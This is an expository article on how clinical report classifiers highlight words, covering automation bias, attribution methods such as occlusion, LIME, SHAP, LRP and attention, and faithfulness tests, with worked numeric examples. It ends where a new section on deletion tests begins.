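# Highlighted Words in Clinical Text Classification: Expert Trust and Expert Decisions

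## What does a report classifier show an expert?

A report classifier is a program that assigns a medical report written in ordinary sentences one or more labels from a fixed list, such as diagnosis codes or tumor types. Hospitals, cancer registries and research groups want these programs because doctors record a great deal as free text, which someone must sort into categories before anyone can count it or bill for it. Sorting by hand is slow, so the classifier proposes a label, and in many designs a trained expert then accepts or corrects it.

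A report classifier often shows an expert more than the label, and may mark the words that counted most towards it. A marked word or phrase is called a highlight, and a report whose words are colored more strongly the more they counted is called a heatmap. In *An Attention Model With Transfer Embeddings to Classify Pneumonia-Related Bilingual Imaging Reports*, the dark words in one report labeled "pneumonia" are "peribronchial", "infiltration", "suspected" and "bronchopneumonia". A doctor might well have underlined the same words, but that would not establish that the colors show how the program reached its label, or that seeing them helps doctors make better decisions.

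### One report, from text to decision

An invented breast biopsy report might read, "Left breast, core needle biopsy. Benign breast tissue. No evidence of carcinoma." Most breast cancers are carcinomas, so this is good news. Such results are common. Doctors in the United States biopsy over a million women a year to find about 250,000 breast cancers, according to Santos, Kamath and colleagues (2023) in *Hierarchical Classification System for Breast Cancer Specimen Report (HCSBC)*, which describes a classifier for reports of this type.

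Their system is a good example of how a classifier processes a report. It sorts each specimen into one or more of seven severity categories: invasive breast cancer, in situ breast cancer (cancer cells that have not spread out of the duct or lobule where they began), high-risk lesion, borderline lesion, non-breast cancer, benign and negative. The program first splits the report into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A language model already trained on about 340,000 pathology reports converts the tokens into numbers that depend on the neighboring words, so "carcinoma" after "no evidence of" gets different numbers from "carcinoma" after "invasive ductal". A final layer then scores each category, and the specimen is labeled with every category that scores above a cut-off. For every category except "negative", a second classifier then picks specific diagnoses, from a list of 59 in all.

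For the invented report, the screen might show "Negative, 0.93". The 0.93 is the confidence score. It can be read as a 93% chance that the label is right only if someone has checked the scores against the correct labels. Dhaubhadel, Mohd-Yusof and colleagues (2020) warn in *Why I'm not Answering* that neural networks make overconfident mistakes on confusing or unfamiliar input. Their classifier for American cancer registries can withhold the label in such cases and leave the report to a human.

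The expert also sees a heatmap, which colors words by their attribution scores. An attribution score is the number an explanation method gives a word for its contribution to the label. In a reassuring heatmap of the invented report, "benign" and "no evidence" would be dark. Some displays add a second color for words that count against the label. Dhaubhadel and colleagues print output that includes both kinds of words, and some of the entries make sense only on a second look. For example, "o'clock" is among the important words for breast cancer because pathologists describe a breast tumor's location as if on a clock face.

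Now suppose the classifier gets the same report wrong. The screen shows "Invasive breast cancer, 0.81", "carcinoma" is the darkest word in the text, and "no" has almost no color. Negation like this is common. In *Deep Learning Approach for Negation and Speculation Detection*, Weng, Liu and Chen (2023) examined 6,000 radiology reports from a Taiwanese hospital group and found that 39% of the important diagnostic keywords were in statements that denied the finding or only speculated about it without any link to an abnormality. They had selected the reports by searching for such keywords, so the share could differ in unselected reports. Still, a program that responds to the keyword alone will raise many false alarms.

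Modern classifiers do much better than that, but they still make mistakes. Santos and colleagues list a small error in which their system labeled a cyst report containing the words "negative for malignant cells" as "benign" instead of "negative". At one outside hospital, the system recognized only about half of the negative specimens. Human annotators also make mistakes. Another report in the list reads "benign breast tissue negative for melanoma", which the human annotation labeled "non-breast cancer" and the classifier correctly labeled "negative". So when an expert and a classifier disagree, the disagreement alone doesn't show which of them is wrong.

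In the last step, the expert accepts or overrides the label. The consequences of that choice depend a good deal on who the expert is.

### Four experts and what each decides

The clinician decides about one patient. After the invented biopsy, the decision might be to return to routine screening or, if the result does not fit the mammogram, to do another biopsy. The clinician can check a label against the whole report and against other sources, including the patient, but many clinicians do not read the whole report. Weng and colleagues cite one survey in which only 55.7% of clinicians read radiology reports thoroughly from beginning to end, and another in which more than 40% read only the conclusions or gave full attention only to them. At their own hospital, the computer system displays important keywords such as "nodule" in a different color. It chooses these words from a list of terms rather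 than with a classifier, but the clinician's experience is much the same because some words stand out from the rest.

A clinical coder, who never treats the patient, turns the record into standard codes, usually from the International Classification of Diseases (ICD), which are used for both payment and statistics. For the invented report, the coder needs to avoid assigning a cancer code to a woman without cancer. The job is laborious. *Optimising the paradigms of human AI collaborative clinical coding* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports that the tenth edition of the ICD has around 68,000 diagnosis codes and that a coder in a Chinese hospital usually handles about 300 cases a month, at a little over half an hour each. It also cites a national survey in which diagnosis coding was right only about two-thirds of the time. The software it describes shows the coder suggested codes, a heatmap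 of the record and similar past cases, and lets the coder adjust the confidence cut-off. Of the four experts, the coder could most easily end up working with highlights all day.

A cancer registry records every new cancer in a population. Its registrars decide whether a report describes a tumor that the registry must record and, if so, what type it is. According to *Classifying Tumor Reportability Status From Unstructured Electronic Pathology Reports Using Language Models* (Gondara, Simkin and colleagues, 2024), older rule-based software at the British Columbia Cancer Registry in Canada picked out about 127,000 pathology reports a year as reportable, and registrars read all of them to find the roughly 38,000 that were not. The rules had trouble because whether a tumor is reportable can depend on the words around a term like "carcinoma." In two of the paper's examples, a high-grade carcinoma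 in the pelvis is reportable, but a basal cell carcinoma on the eyebrow, a common skin cancer, is not. Since January 2024, a pair of language models has sorted the reports that the rules pick out.

A registrar can see highlights only if the registry has built a screen to display them, and only on reports that reach that screen. If a filter wrongly drops a report earlier, no one can inspect its highlights.

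Epidemiologists are even further removed from individual reports, because they study disease in whole populations and work with counts built from thousands of labels. A typical study, *Rule-Based Information Extraction from Free-Text Pathology Reports*, covers breast cancer trends in South Africa between 2008 and 2019, using reports from a laboratory network with about 226 sites. At that level, epidemiologists see totals rather than heatmaps, and they can't tell from a total which reports were misclassified. Errors that fall evenly in both directions may partly cancel out, but misread negations don't, because they all add cancers that are not there. If British Columbia had counted every report its rules picked out, its count of reportable reports would have been about 40% too high (127,000 instead of 89,000). Epidemiologists therefore depend on how coders and registrars handled individual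 labels, and on how the highlights influenced them.

### Trust and reliance

Researchers who study how people use such systems distinguish trust from reliance. Trust is an attitude, the belief that the classifier is right, while reliance is behavior, whether the expert accepts the label or overrides it. Raees and Papangelis (2026) make this distinction in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of the field. *Trust and Reliance in XAI* (2022), where XAI means explainable AI, argues that questionnaires are suited to measuring attitudes and records of actual choices to measuring behavior. A study that measures one and reports on the other can cause confusion.

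With a label that is either right or wrong and an expert who either accepts or overrides it, there are four possible outcomes:

| | Expert accepts the label | Expert overrides the label |
|---|---|---|
| **Label is right** | Correct acceptance | Under-reliance |
| **Label is wrong** | Over-reliance | Correct override |

A coder who let the wrong label "invasive breast cancer" stand on the invented report would be over-relying on the classifier, while one who struck out a correct "negative" would be under-relying on it. The goal, which the literature calls appropriate reliance, is to tell right labels from wrong ones, keeping the right ones and rejecting the wrong ones.

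Highlights that make experts trust a good classifier more may not help them. Suppose the classifier is right on 90 reports out of 100. An expert who trusts it completely accepts every label, gets 90 right, and catches none of the ten errors. The classifier would have got the same score without the expert. Raees and Papangelis likewise point out that people who go along with every suggestion from an accurate system can perform well while merely complying.

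Trusting the classifier less across the board does not help either. An expert who overrides ten labels at random will on average spoil nine right ones and, at best, correct one wrong one, which lowers the number of correct labels from 90 to 82. *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI* (2023) sets the strict requirement that people should hold back from relying on the system if, and only if, relying on it would be wrong. A general level of trust, high or low, cannot meet this requirement because it is the same for every report. The expert needs something that distinguishes the right labels from the wrong ones.

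A second reason for caution about trust scores is that people rely on systems for reasons other than trust. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) lists saving time and reducing workload among them. A registrar with a backlog may accept a label she doubts. She would report low trust on a questionnaire, but the registry's database would not distinguish her acceptance from that of a colleague who trusted the label.

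Direct evidence on experts is also scarce for a field this size. Raees and Papangelis found 22 studies that measured appropriate reliance from people's behavior, and 20 of them used novices.

### Automation bias and its two errors

Over-reliance is associated with automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice instead of checking for oneself. Researchers first described this bias in aviation and later in clinical decision support, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review from October 2026. It produces two different errors, which Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017) explain in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*.

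A commission error is following wrong advice, as when the coder sees "invasive breast cancer" and enters a cancer code. An omission error is missing something because the machine did not flag it. In a different biopsy report, long and mostly benign, one line near the end might mention a small focus of carcinoma. If the classifier labels the report "benign", the reassured clinician may never reach that line. When Lyell and colleagues had medical students prescribe drugs with the help of computer alerts, the students made more of both kinds of error with faulty alerts than with no alerts.

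Highlights can also lead to an omission error when the expert does open the report. Coloring some words implies that the others matter less, so the expert may overlook the line about the carcinoma if it is in plain black between two colored phrases.

Reassurance may be the more dangerous kind of advice. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* notes that automation bias is reportedly strongest when the machine says a case is normal. In *MDEF-AI*, Karraz and Shahin (2026) propose a separate term, "AI Omission Trust", for treating the absence of an alert as evidence that all is well. They reserve "automation bias" for advice that the software actually gives. Their paper is conceptual and has no data, and the older definition of automation bias covers both errors. But they point out that a wrong alert is logged, whereas when a clinician misses a cancer that the software also missed,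 the record shows only the clinician's oversight.

### Two hopes and a worry

People who build highlights into these systems generally hope for one of two things, the simpler of which is speed. Ozyegen, Kabe and Cevik (2021), in *Word-level Text Highlighting of Medical Texts for Telehealth Services*, wanted to mark the important words in patients' messages so that doctors in an online chat service could answer sooner and with less mental effort. Highlights can save little time on a biopsy report of three short sentences, but they could save much more for a coder who spends half an hour on a hospital record. Because readers save time by skipping some of the text, the benefit depends on how well the highlighted words are chosen.

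The more ambitious hope is that highlights expose mistakes. In the bad heatmap, "carcinoma" is dark and "no" is almost blank, so an expert who looks carefully can see that the classifier probably ignored "no", and can override the label. Highlights would then help experts tell good labels from bad ones, which general trust in the classifier cannot do. This works only if the colors are faithful, meaning that they reflect what the classifier actually used. It is not enough for them to be plausible, meaning that they look convincing to an expert.

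Highlights may persuade an expert even when the label is wrong. If a classifier mislabels a report "invasive breast cancer" and highlights "carcinoma" darkly, the heatmap looks like that of a real cancer report. An expert looking for a reason finds a word that would justify the label, and may accept it without checking further. The same worry applies to large language models, which can supply a free-text rationale, an explanation in whole sentences. *College students' metacognitive awareness of generative-AI reliance*, from September 2026, cautions that a fluent explanation may make advice more credible even when the reasoning behind it is weak.

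Argument alone can't easily settle whether the second hope or the worry is right, because both start from the same screen and differ in whether the expert notices that "no" has no color. Even a careful expert may not notice. Lyell and colleagues point to earlier studies in which some people followed wrong advice even after they had looked at all the information they needed to reject it.

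## How are the highlighted words chosen?

If a heatmap strongly highlights "carcinoma" but not the "no" before it, the classifier may have ignored the negation, or it may have taken the negation fully into account and the display left it out. The heatmap can look identical in both cases. To tell which happened, readers need some knowledge of how the method computes attribution scores and which scores the display turns into color.

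An invented report of just two words, "No carcinoma", is small enough to work through by hand. Suppose a classifier gives these probabilities for the label "malignant":

| Text | Probability of "malignant" |
|---|---|
| Neither word | 0.10 |
| "carcinoma" alone | 0.90 |
| "no" alone | 0.10 |
| "no carcinoma" | 0.30 |

This classifier handles negation fairly well. Adding "no" cuts the probability from 0.90 to 0.30, so with a cut-off of 0.5 the classifier would correctly withhold the label. But "no" has no effect on its own, so there is no obvious way to divide the final 0.30 between it and "carcinoma", and different methods divide it differently.

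### Deleting words

The most direct method is occlusion. The software deletes one word, runs the classifier again and records the change:

score of a word = f(whole report) − f(report without that word)

Here f is the probability the classifier assigns to the label. Removing "carcinoma" lowers the probability from 0.30 to 0.10, so "carcinoma" scores +0.20. Removing "no" raises it from 0.30 to 0.90, so "no" scores −0.60. A positive score means the word raised the probability of the label, and a negative score means the word lowered it.

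Occlusion is easy to explain to a doctor, but it handles repetition badly. If a report mentions "carcinoma" under "Diagnosis" and again in a comment, deleting either mention may leave the probability at 0.90 because the other is still there. Both mentions then score zero, even though the classifier relies entirely on that word. The scores also can't be added up in a useful way. If two words score 0.20 and −0.60, and the probability with neither word is 0.10, adding the scores to that probability gives −0.30, which is not a valid probability.

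SHAP (Shapley additive explanations) deals with both problems by testing words in combination. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, took the formula from game theory, where Shapley values divide a payoff among players who earned it together. In principle, SHAP starts from an empty text, adds the words one at a time, and records how much each one changes the probability. Because the order matters, it averages each word's changes over all possible orders.

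Two words have only two orders. If "carcinoma" comes first, it raises the probability from 0.10 to 0.90, a change of +0.80, and "no" then lowers it by 0.60. If "no" comes first, it changes nothing, and "carcinoma" then adds 0.20. The average for "carcinoma" is +0.50 and the average for "no" is −0.30. These do add up: 0.10 + 0.50 − 0.30 = 0.30. For a report of M words, the formula for word i is

φ(i) = Σ [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ f(S plus i) − f(S) ]

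The sum runs over every set S of words that leaves out i, and |S| is the number of words in the set. The first bracket is the share of all orderings of the words in which exactly the words in S come before i. The second bracket is the change from adding word i to S.

Lundberg and Lee prove that, among methods that give each word a fixed score and add the scores up, only this one meets three conditions. The scores must add up to the classifier's output, an absent word must score zero, and a word's score must not fall if the classifier changes so that the word makes at least as much difference as before in every combination of words. Repetition is also no longer a problem, because the two mentions of "carcinoma" would share the credit at +0.40 each.

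The proof can make SHAP sound more authoritative than it is. It shows that the division follows certain rules, but a reader of the heatmap may want to know how much each word adds in the actual report. That report contains "no", and "carcinoma" adds only 0.20 to it. Most of the +0.50 for "carcinoma" comes from its effect in a text without "no".

A 100-word report has about 10³⁰ possible combinations of words, so SHAP software has to estimate the scores from a small fraction of them. It also has to give the classifier something in place of each missing word. Lundberg and Lee's definition averages over what might have stood there given the remaining words, but the usual shortcuts treat words as independent of one another. That assumption fits medical prose poorly, because words such as "no", "evidence" and "of" often occur together.

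*Evaluation of LIME and SHAP in Explaining Automatic ICD-10 Classifications* (Dolk, Davidsen and colleagues, 2022) provides a real example from Swedish discharge summaries in gastrointestinal care. The classifier assigned one summary the code K85.9, acute pancreatitis. The average output for that code was −1.04 and the output for this summary was 1.96, so the scores of all the words in it should add up to the difference, about 3.00. A probability can't exceed 1, so these are presumably the classifier's raw outputs, before conversion to probabilities. A score of 0.5 on that scale is not comparable to a score of 0.5 in the two-word example.

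### Fitting a simpler model with LIME

LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) is slightly older than SHAP and also works by deleting words. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced it in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016). Their idea was to replace the complicated classifier with a simple formula that imitates it for texts close to the report in question. For a written report, the software proceeds as follows:

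1. It makes many copies of the report, each with a random set of words missing.
2. It runs the classifier on every copy and records the probability.
3. It gives each copy a weight according to how closely the copy resembles the original, weight = exp(−distance² / width²), where the width sets how quickly the weight drops off.
4. It picks at most K words that best account for the recorded probabilities.
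5. It fits a formula g, which gives each of the K words a fixed number of points, so that the weighted error, Σ weight × (f − g)², is as small as possible.

The points are the attribution scores. They depend on the weights in the third step. In the two-word report, suppose the full text gets a weight of 1, each one-word text ½, and the empty text ¼. The best fit then gives "carcinoma" +0.40 and "no" −0.40. With equal weights, it gives +0.50 and −0.30, the same as SHAP. If nearly all the weight goes to texts very close to the original, the scores approach those from occlusion.

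| Method | Score for "carcinoma" | Score for "no" |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | +0.20 | −0.60 |
| LIME (weights 1, ½, ½, ¼) | +0.40 | −0.40 |
| SHAP | +0.50 | −0.30 |

The three rows describe the same classifier and the same report, but "no" is the more important word in the first row and the less important one in the last. All three rows are correct, because each method measures something slightly different.

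Lundberg and Lee also noticed the connection between LIME and SHAP. They criticize LIME's original weights as a rule of thumb and derive the weights that turn LIME's calculation into SHAP's. A text that keeps s of the M words gets the weight (M − 1) / [C(M, s) × s × (M − s)], where C(M, s) is the number of ways to choose s words from M. This weight is infinite for the empty text and the full report, which forces the formula to match the classifier exactly for both. LIME's original weights do not guarantee this match. In the two-word example above, LIME's formula gives the full report a probability of 0.37, while the classifier gives 0.30.

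Negation poses a more basic problem for LIME. The fitted formula gives "no" a fixed number of points, but the real effect of "no" is zero in one text and −0.60 in another. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that when a word's effect varies like this even among texts close to the report, there may be no faithful explanation of this kind. They suggest measuring how well the formula fits and showing the result to the user, which seems sensible.

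Their best-known illustration shows a patient whom a classifier has labeled as having flu, with "sneeze" and "headache" in green as evidence for the label and "no fatigue" in red as evidence against it. A doctor would find this display easy to read because "no fatigue" is a single item, as it might be in a list of symptoms. In running text, however, the version of LIME they describe treats "no" and "fatigue" as separate words. It also deletes every occurrence of a word at once, so the "no" in "no fever" and the "no" in "no carcinoma" get one joint score.

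LIME's copies are random, so two runs on the same report can mark different words. Using more copies makes this less likely but takes longer. Ribeiro and colleagues used 5,000 copies when they timed the method on a laptop, while Dolk and colleagues used 100 because their computing power was limited. Spannaus, Hanson and colleagues, who classify cancer pathology reports, warn in *Topological Interpretability for Deep-Learning* (2023) that both LIME and SHAP can give very different results for similar inputs. The evidence they cite for LIME's instability comes from general benchmark data rather than medical text.

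### Working backwards through the network

Occlusion, LIME and SHAP in its general form treat the classifier as a sealed box. Software with access to the inside of a neural network can do without the repeated deletions. It is possible to calculate how fast the label's score would change if the numbers that represent a word changed slightly. This rate of change is the gradient. The simplest gradient method, called sensitivity analysis, squares it:

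R = (∂f / ∂x)²

Here x is one of the numbers that represent the word, and adding up R over all of them gives the word's score.

Sensitivity analysis is fast, but Arras, Horn and colleagues (2016), in *What is Relevant in a Text Document?*, point out that a word's gradient is a poor measure of its contribution. If a report mentions carcinoma five times, the classifier's confidence may be so high that a small change to any one mention barely affects it. The gradients for those mentions are then close to zero, even though the mentions determined the label. Squaring the gradients also removes their sign, so sensitivity analysis can't distinguish a word that counts for the label from one that counts against it. A variant called input × gradient multiplies each unsquared gradient by its input value, so the results can be positive or negative.

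Arras and colleagues prefer layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which they adapted from image classifiers and tested on newsgroup posts. LRP starts from the label's score at the top of the network and passes it down one layer at a time. Each unit k in the network has some relevance R(k), which it divides among the units j that feed into it:

R(j ← k) = R(k) × z(j, k) / Σ z(j, k)

The quantity z(j, k) is what unit j supplied to unit k when the network processed the report, and the sum covers all the units that supplied something to k. If unit k has a relevance of 2 and received +3 from one unit and −1 from another, it passes +3 back to the first and −1 to the second, so the total stays at 2. Where the network kept only the strongest response in the text, the position that produced it gets all the relevance. At the bottom of the network, the software adds up the relevance of all the numbers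 that represent a word to get the word's attribution score.

Much like SHAP scores, LRP scores can be positive or negative and add up to the label's score. But they cannot be calculated from the table of four probabilities, because they depend on the network's internal structure. Two classifiers that give the same probabilities for every text can therefore produce different heatmaps.

### Attention weights and diagnosis codes

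Many text classifiers contain a component called attention, which sets how much weight each part of the text gets when the network combines the parts. These weights need no further calculation, so they are convenient to display as highlights.

An influential example is CAML (Convolutional Attention for Multi-Label classification), which assigns diagnosis and procedure codes to clinical text. Mullenbach, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2018), in *Explainable Prediction of Medical Codes from Clinical Text*, trained it on nearly 48,000 discharge summaries from intensive care. The summaries average about 1,500 words and 16 codes each, out of almost 9,000 possible codes. A passage that justifies a heart failure code is unlikely to also justify a pneumonia code, so CAML computes separate attention weights for each code.

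First, the network moves a window of a few words along the text and converts the words at each position n into a list of numbers, h(n). For each code it has also learned another list of numbers, u, which describes what relevant text looks like. The product u·h(n) is high where the text matches. The attention weight at position n is

α(n) = exp(u·h(n)) / Σ exp(u·h(m))

where the sum runs over all positions m in the document. This makes every weight positive and makes the weights add up to 1. CAML then uses the weights to form an average of the whole document, v = Σ α(n) h(n), and calculates the probability of the code from that:

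probability = sigmoid(β·v + b)

The sigmoid function converts any number to one between 0 and 1. β is another list of learned numbers for the code, and b is a constant.

Mullenbach and colleagues displayed a snippet made up of the four-word run with the highest weight and five words on either side. For the code "aneurysm of other visceral artery", the middle four words were "hepatic artery branch pseudoaneurysm", a nearly ideal highlight. For "systolic heart failure", the middle of the snippet was about severe leakage of a heart valve, and the physician who rated the snippets did not find this one informative.

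Substituting the expression for v into the last formula shows that position n contributes α(n) × β·h(n) to the code. The highlight shows only α(n), which is always positive. The other factor, β·h(n), can be negative, in which case a heavily weighted phrase counts against the code, but the reader can't tell this from the attention weight alone. A strong highlight also doesn't imply strong evidence. The weights add up to 1 whether the probability of the code is 0.95 or 0.02, so some phrase always gets the strongest highlight.

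Newer coding software combines attention with gradients. In *The Anatomy of Evidence*, Beckh, Studeny and colleagues (2025) examined classifiers that use a more standard form of attention than CAML's because it is more stable. They chose the highlights with AttInGrad, which had done best in earlier tests. For each token, AttInGrad takes the square root of the sum of the squared input × gradient values and multiplies it by the attention weight. Neither number can be negative. AttInGrad may well find the right words, but it can't mark a word as evidence against a code, so a "no" with a high score appears in the same color as "carcinoma".

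### A classifier built to show its words

All these methods explain a classifier built for accuracy. A classifier can also be designed so that its word scores are part of the decision. Martina, Ventura and Frasconi (2020) did this in *Classification of cancer pathology reports* for a cancer registry in Tuscany, with about 85,000 labeled reports in Italian. The task was to assign each tumor one of 61 sites in the body and one of 134 cell types.

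Their classifier, MAXi, first processes the report in both directions, so that the numbers for each word reflect the text around it. It then gives every word a score between 0 and 1 for every class. The score of a class for the whole report is simply the highest score that any word has for it:

f(class j) = maximum over all words t of u(j, t)

If "prostate" scores 0.95 for the class "prostate gland" and no other word scores higher, the report also scores 0.95 for that class. The display underlines words in a different color for each class, using the strongest shade for scores above 0.8, a medium shade for 0.3 to 0.8 and a faint shade for 0.1 to 0.3. Words below 0.1 stay unmarked. One report about a polyp 20 cm from the anal opening had words underlined in three colors, for colon, rectum and anus. The registry had labeled it rectum, but Martina and colleagues remark that the human rectum is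 only about 12 cm long, so the colors reflected a real ambiguity.

MAXi's colors are much more closely connected to the label than attention weights are, because the number that sets the darkest word's color is also the class's score. But the score at "prostate" also depends on the surrounding words, and the display doesn't show which of them mattered. This would make negation hard to see. A classifier of this design could account for "no" in "no carcinoma" by lowering the score at "carcinoma", but "no" itself would stay blank, and the reader would have to guess why "carcinoma" was pale. Martina and colleagues did not examine this, since their labeled reports all described tumors.

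The design also lowers accuracy. MAXi named the right site in 88.0% of reports, against 90.3% for MAX, a similar classifier without the restriction. For cell type, the figures were 73.4% and 84.6%. The loss was largest for rare cell types, and on a measure that counts every type equally, MAXi scored 31.3 out of 100 and MAX scored 59.2. The two classifiers disagreed on the cell type in more than a fifth of reports. If a registry used MAX for the labels and MAXi for the colors, the colors in those reports would explain a label that the registrar does not see.

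### Passages quoted by a language model

Another method is to ask a large language model to classify the report and quote the sentences that support its label. Software can then find those sentences in the report and highlight them. On screen, the result may look just like a SHAP heatmap.

A language model, however, generates the quotation one token at a time, like the rest of its text. No one has deleted the quoted passage and measured how the label changes, or traced the label back through the network. The quotation may point the expert to exactly the right line, but it is text about the label and doesn't measure what produced it.

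A quotation can influence the label only if the model writes the quotation first, and even then, any other word in the report may also have influenced it. Searching the report for the quoted words helps catch invented quotations, but it doesn't show whether the passage affected the label. Testing that requires deleting the passage and running the model again, which is called occlusion.

The link is weaker still when one model supplies the label and another supplies the reasons. Hou and Wang (2025) did this in *Explainable AI for Clinical Outcome Prediction* to compare types of explanation. A medical language model, UmlsBERT, predicted from admission notes whether intensive care patients would die in the hospital. Hou and Wang then gave GPT-4 the note, the predicted outcome and six example notes, and asked for the top three reasons for and against the prediction. GPT-4 had no access to the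 inner workings of UmlsBERT, so it could only offer reasons why someone might make that prediction. It could presumably have done the same for the opposite prediction.

### From scores to colors

After scoring the words, researchers must decide how many to highlight. Hou and Wang highlighted the top 30% of words by attention weight. Dolk and colleagues highlighted the ten words with the greatest impact. Beckh and colleagues set a threshold using a separate batch of records. These rules can highlight very different amounts of text. In a 1,500-word discharge summary, the 30% rule highlights 450 words and the ten-word rule highlights ten. In a 12-word biopsy report, the 30% rule highlights about four words and the ten-word rule still highlights ten. Only a threshold can leave a report unmarked, which is arguably the right result when no word stands out.

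MAXi uses a fixed scale for color strength, so a given shade means the same in every report. The alternative is to give the highest-scoring word in each report the darkest color and shade the rest in proportion. Attention weights practically require this, because the average weight in a text of 1,500 words is less than 0.001, and a word with that weight would have no visible shading on a scale from 0 to 1. But then every report has a dark word, even if the classifier found almost nothing in it.

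A classifier might also split a word into pieces and score each one, such as +0.40 for "carcin" and −0.10 for "oma". Hou and Wang joined such pieces back into whole words, as any display for clinicians should. "Carcinoma" then scores +0.30 if the software adds the scores, +0.15 if it averages them and +0.40 if it takes the highest. Adding tends to favor long medical terms, which have more pieces. Designers may also want to hide little words such as "of" and "with", which look silly when highlighted, but they need to be careful because standard lists of words to ignore often include "no" and "not".

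The choice between one color and two matters most for negation. All three methods in the earlier table give "carcinoma" a positive score and "no" a negative one. A two-color display shows that "carcinoma" counts toward the label "malignant" and "no" counts against it, which fairly represents how this classifier works. A display that shows only positive scores highlights "carcinoma" and leaves "no" blank, so it looks the same as the heatmap of a classifier that ignores negation, even though "no" reduced the probability by two-thirds.

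This would do little harm if the screen showed only the correct label. When there are just two possible labels, the scores for "not malignant" are the scores for "malignant" with the signs reversed, so a positive-only display for "not malignant" would highlight "no". But software for diagnosis codes usually explains the codes it suggests, and no code exists for the absence of cancer in a report. If a coder has lowered the cut-off to 0.25 to avoid missing anything, "malignant" appears as a suggestion at 0.30, with "carcinoma" in color and "no", the best reason to reject the suggestion, in plain black.

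The colors in two-color displays have no agreed meaning. SHAP's standard display uses red for words that support the label and blue for words that count against it. Dolk and colleagues recolored the output of both SHAP and LIME to keep the design from swaying their raters, using green for support and red for opposition. Red therefore has opposite meanings in the two displays, so anyone who uses two such systems needs a legend on the screen.

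Even with a legend, people do not read color strength accurately. In *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022) showed 50 online workers 150 short review sentences with randomly colored words and asked how important a given word was to the model. The ratings should have depended only on color, but workers rated short words lower, and capital letters also affected the ratings. Length probably matters because a longer word has a larger colored area. *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations* (2023) reproduced the effects of length and capitals with Wikipedia texts, using both random colors and real SHAP scores.

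The participants were laypeople reading everyday text, and word length may affect clinicians less when they read reports they know well. If it doesn't, clinicians will tend to see "no" as less important than "carcinoma" because it is shorter, even when the display colors it correctly. Schuff and colleagues found that bar charts removed the effect of word length.

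## Do the highlights show what the classifier used?

Even a clinician who reads the colors correctly learns only what the explanation method computed, which may differ from what the classifier used. Faithfulness is how well the scores reflect what the classifier used. It is easy to confuse with plausibility, which is how convincing the highlights look. Researchers often measure plausibility by comparing the highlights with words that experts have marked. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a collection of data and measures for testing text explanations, point out that agreement with human marks does not establish that the classifier relied on those words.

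### A sensible word and a template phrase

Suppose a cancer registry receives pathology reports from two hospitals. One is a cancer center where most specimens are malignant, and its software prints "Synoptic report to follow" at the end of every report. The classifier has learned to associate that phrase with cancer. One report from the center also contains the word "carcinoma", and no other words in it make any difference to the label:

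| Text | Probability of "malignant" |
|---|---|
| "carcinoma" and the template phrase | 0.94 |
| Template phrase only | 0.92 |
| "carcinoma" only | 0.40 |

The screen highlights "carcinoma", which any registrar would find plausible. But deleting "carcinoma" lowers the probability by only 0.02, while deleting the template phrase lowers it by 0.54. This could happen if the display used attention weights or a passage quoted by a language model, since neither has to match a word's effect on the label.

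The label on this report is correct and does no harm. But the classifier will also label the center's next benign specimen malignant because of the template phrase. If that report contains "no evidence of carcinoma" and the screen again highlights "carcinoma", the registrar may well notice the mistake, but she will think the classifier misread the negation and will not suspect the last line.

Classifiers do pick up clues of this kind. Ding, Sheng and colleagues (2023), in *Backdoor Adjustment of Confounding by Provenance for Robust Text Classification*, trained classifiers to detect drug abuse in notes from two sources, one where 41.1% of the notes recorded it and one where 19.8% did. They kept the training mix fixed and varied how many of the positive test notes came from each source. As more came from the source with the lower rate, an ordinary classifier began to score lower than a version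 adjusted for the source, by up to 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1. When the mix shifted the other way, the ordinary version scored 0.01 to 0.02 higher. One would expect this if the classifier used the source as a clue, though the effect was modest. *CausaLM* (2020) gives an invented example in which a classifier relies on one doctor's wordy style, so it does well on his notes and could fail on a terser colleague's.

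Clinical notes contain a lot of template text that a classifier could learn from. The tool in *Clinical Note Bloat Reduction for Efficient LLM Use* (2026) removed between 45% and 49% of the text in a collection of clinical notes because it looked templated. In one prediction task, the AUROC (where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect) was 0.747 before the removal and 0.745 to 0.751 after it. A classifier can evidently perform about as well without template text, but one trained on notes that include it may still use it.

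### Deleting the highlighted words

The usual tests of faithfulness delete words and run the classifier again. DeYoung and colleagues define two:

comprehensiveness = f(whole report) − f(report without the highlighted words)

sufficiency = f(whole report) − f(highlighted words alone)

As before, f is the probability of the label. Faithful highlights should have high comprehensiveness, because f falls when they are removed, and low sufficiency, because f is almost as high with the highlights alone as with the whole report. Confusingly, a low sufficiency score means that the words are sufficient. In the template example, "carcinoma" has a comprehensiveness of 0.02 and a sufficiency of 0.54, so it fails both tests. The template phrase passes both, with a comprehensiveness of 0.54 and a sufficiency of 0.02. *Evaluation and LLM-Guided Learning of ICD Coding Rationales* (2025) applies the same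 subtraction to diagnosis codes, but uses the classifier's performance over many records instead of a single probability.

A heatmap has many shades, so researchers must choose a cutoff for which words count as highlighted. DeYoung and colleagues take the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words in turn and average the results. They also test randomly chosen words, which is essential because deleting half of any text is likely to change the classifier's output.

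Their results show that highlights can do well on one standard and badly on the other. In one task, a classifier read articles about clinical trials and decided whether a treatment had raised, lowered or not changed some outcome, and doctors marked the evidence. Attention weights scored 0.506 for agreement with the doctors' marks, against 0.014 for random words, but their comprehensiveness was −0.002, no better than random. Gradients scored only 0.016 for agreement but had the highest comprehensiveness, 0.046. All these differences are hard to interpret because the classifier performed poorly. With an accurate classifier of movie reviews, the pattern was weaker but similar. Attention agreed best with the human marks, while LIME agreed with them hardly better than chance but had the highest comprehensiveness, 0.187 against 0.129 for attention.

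### Does deletion break the test?

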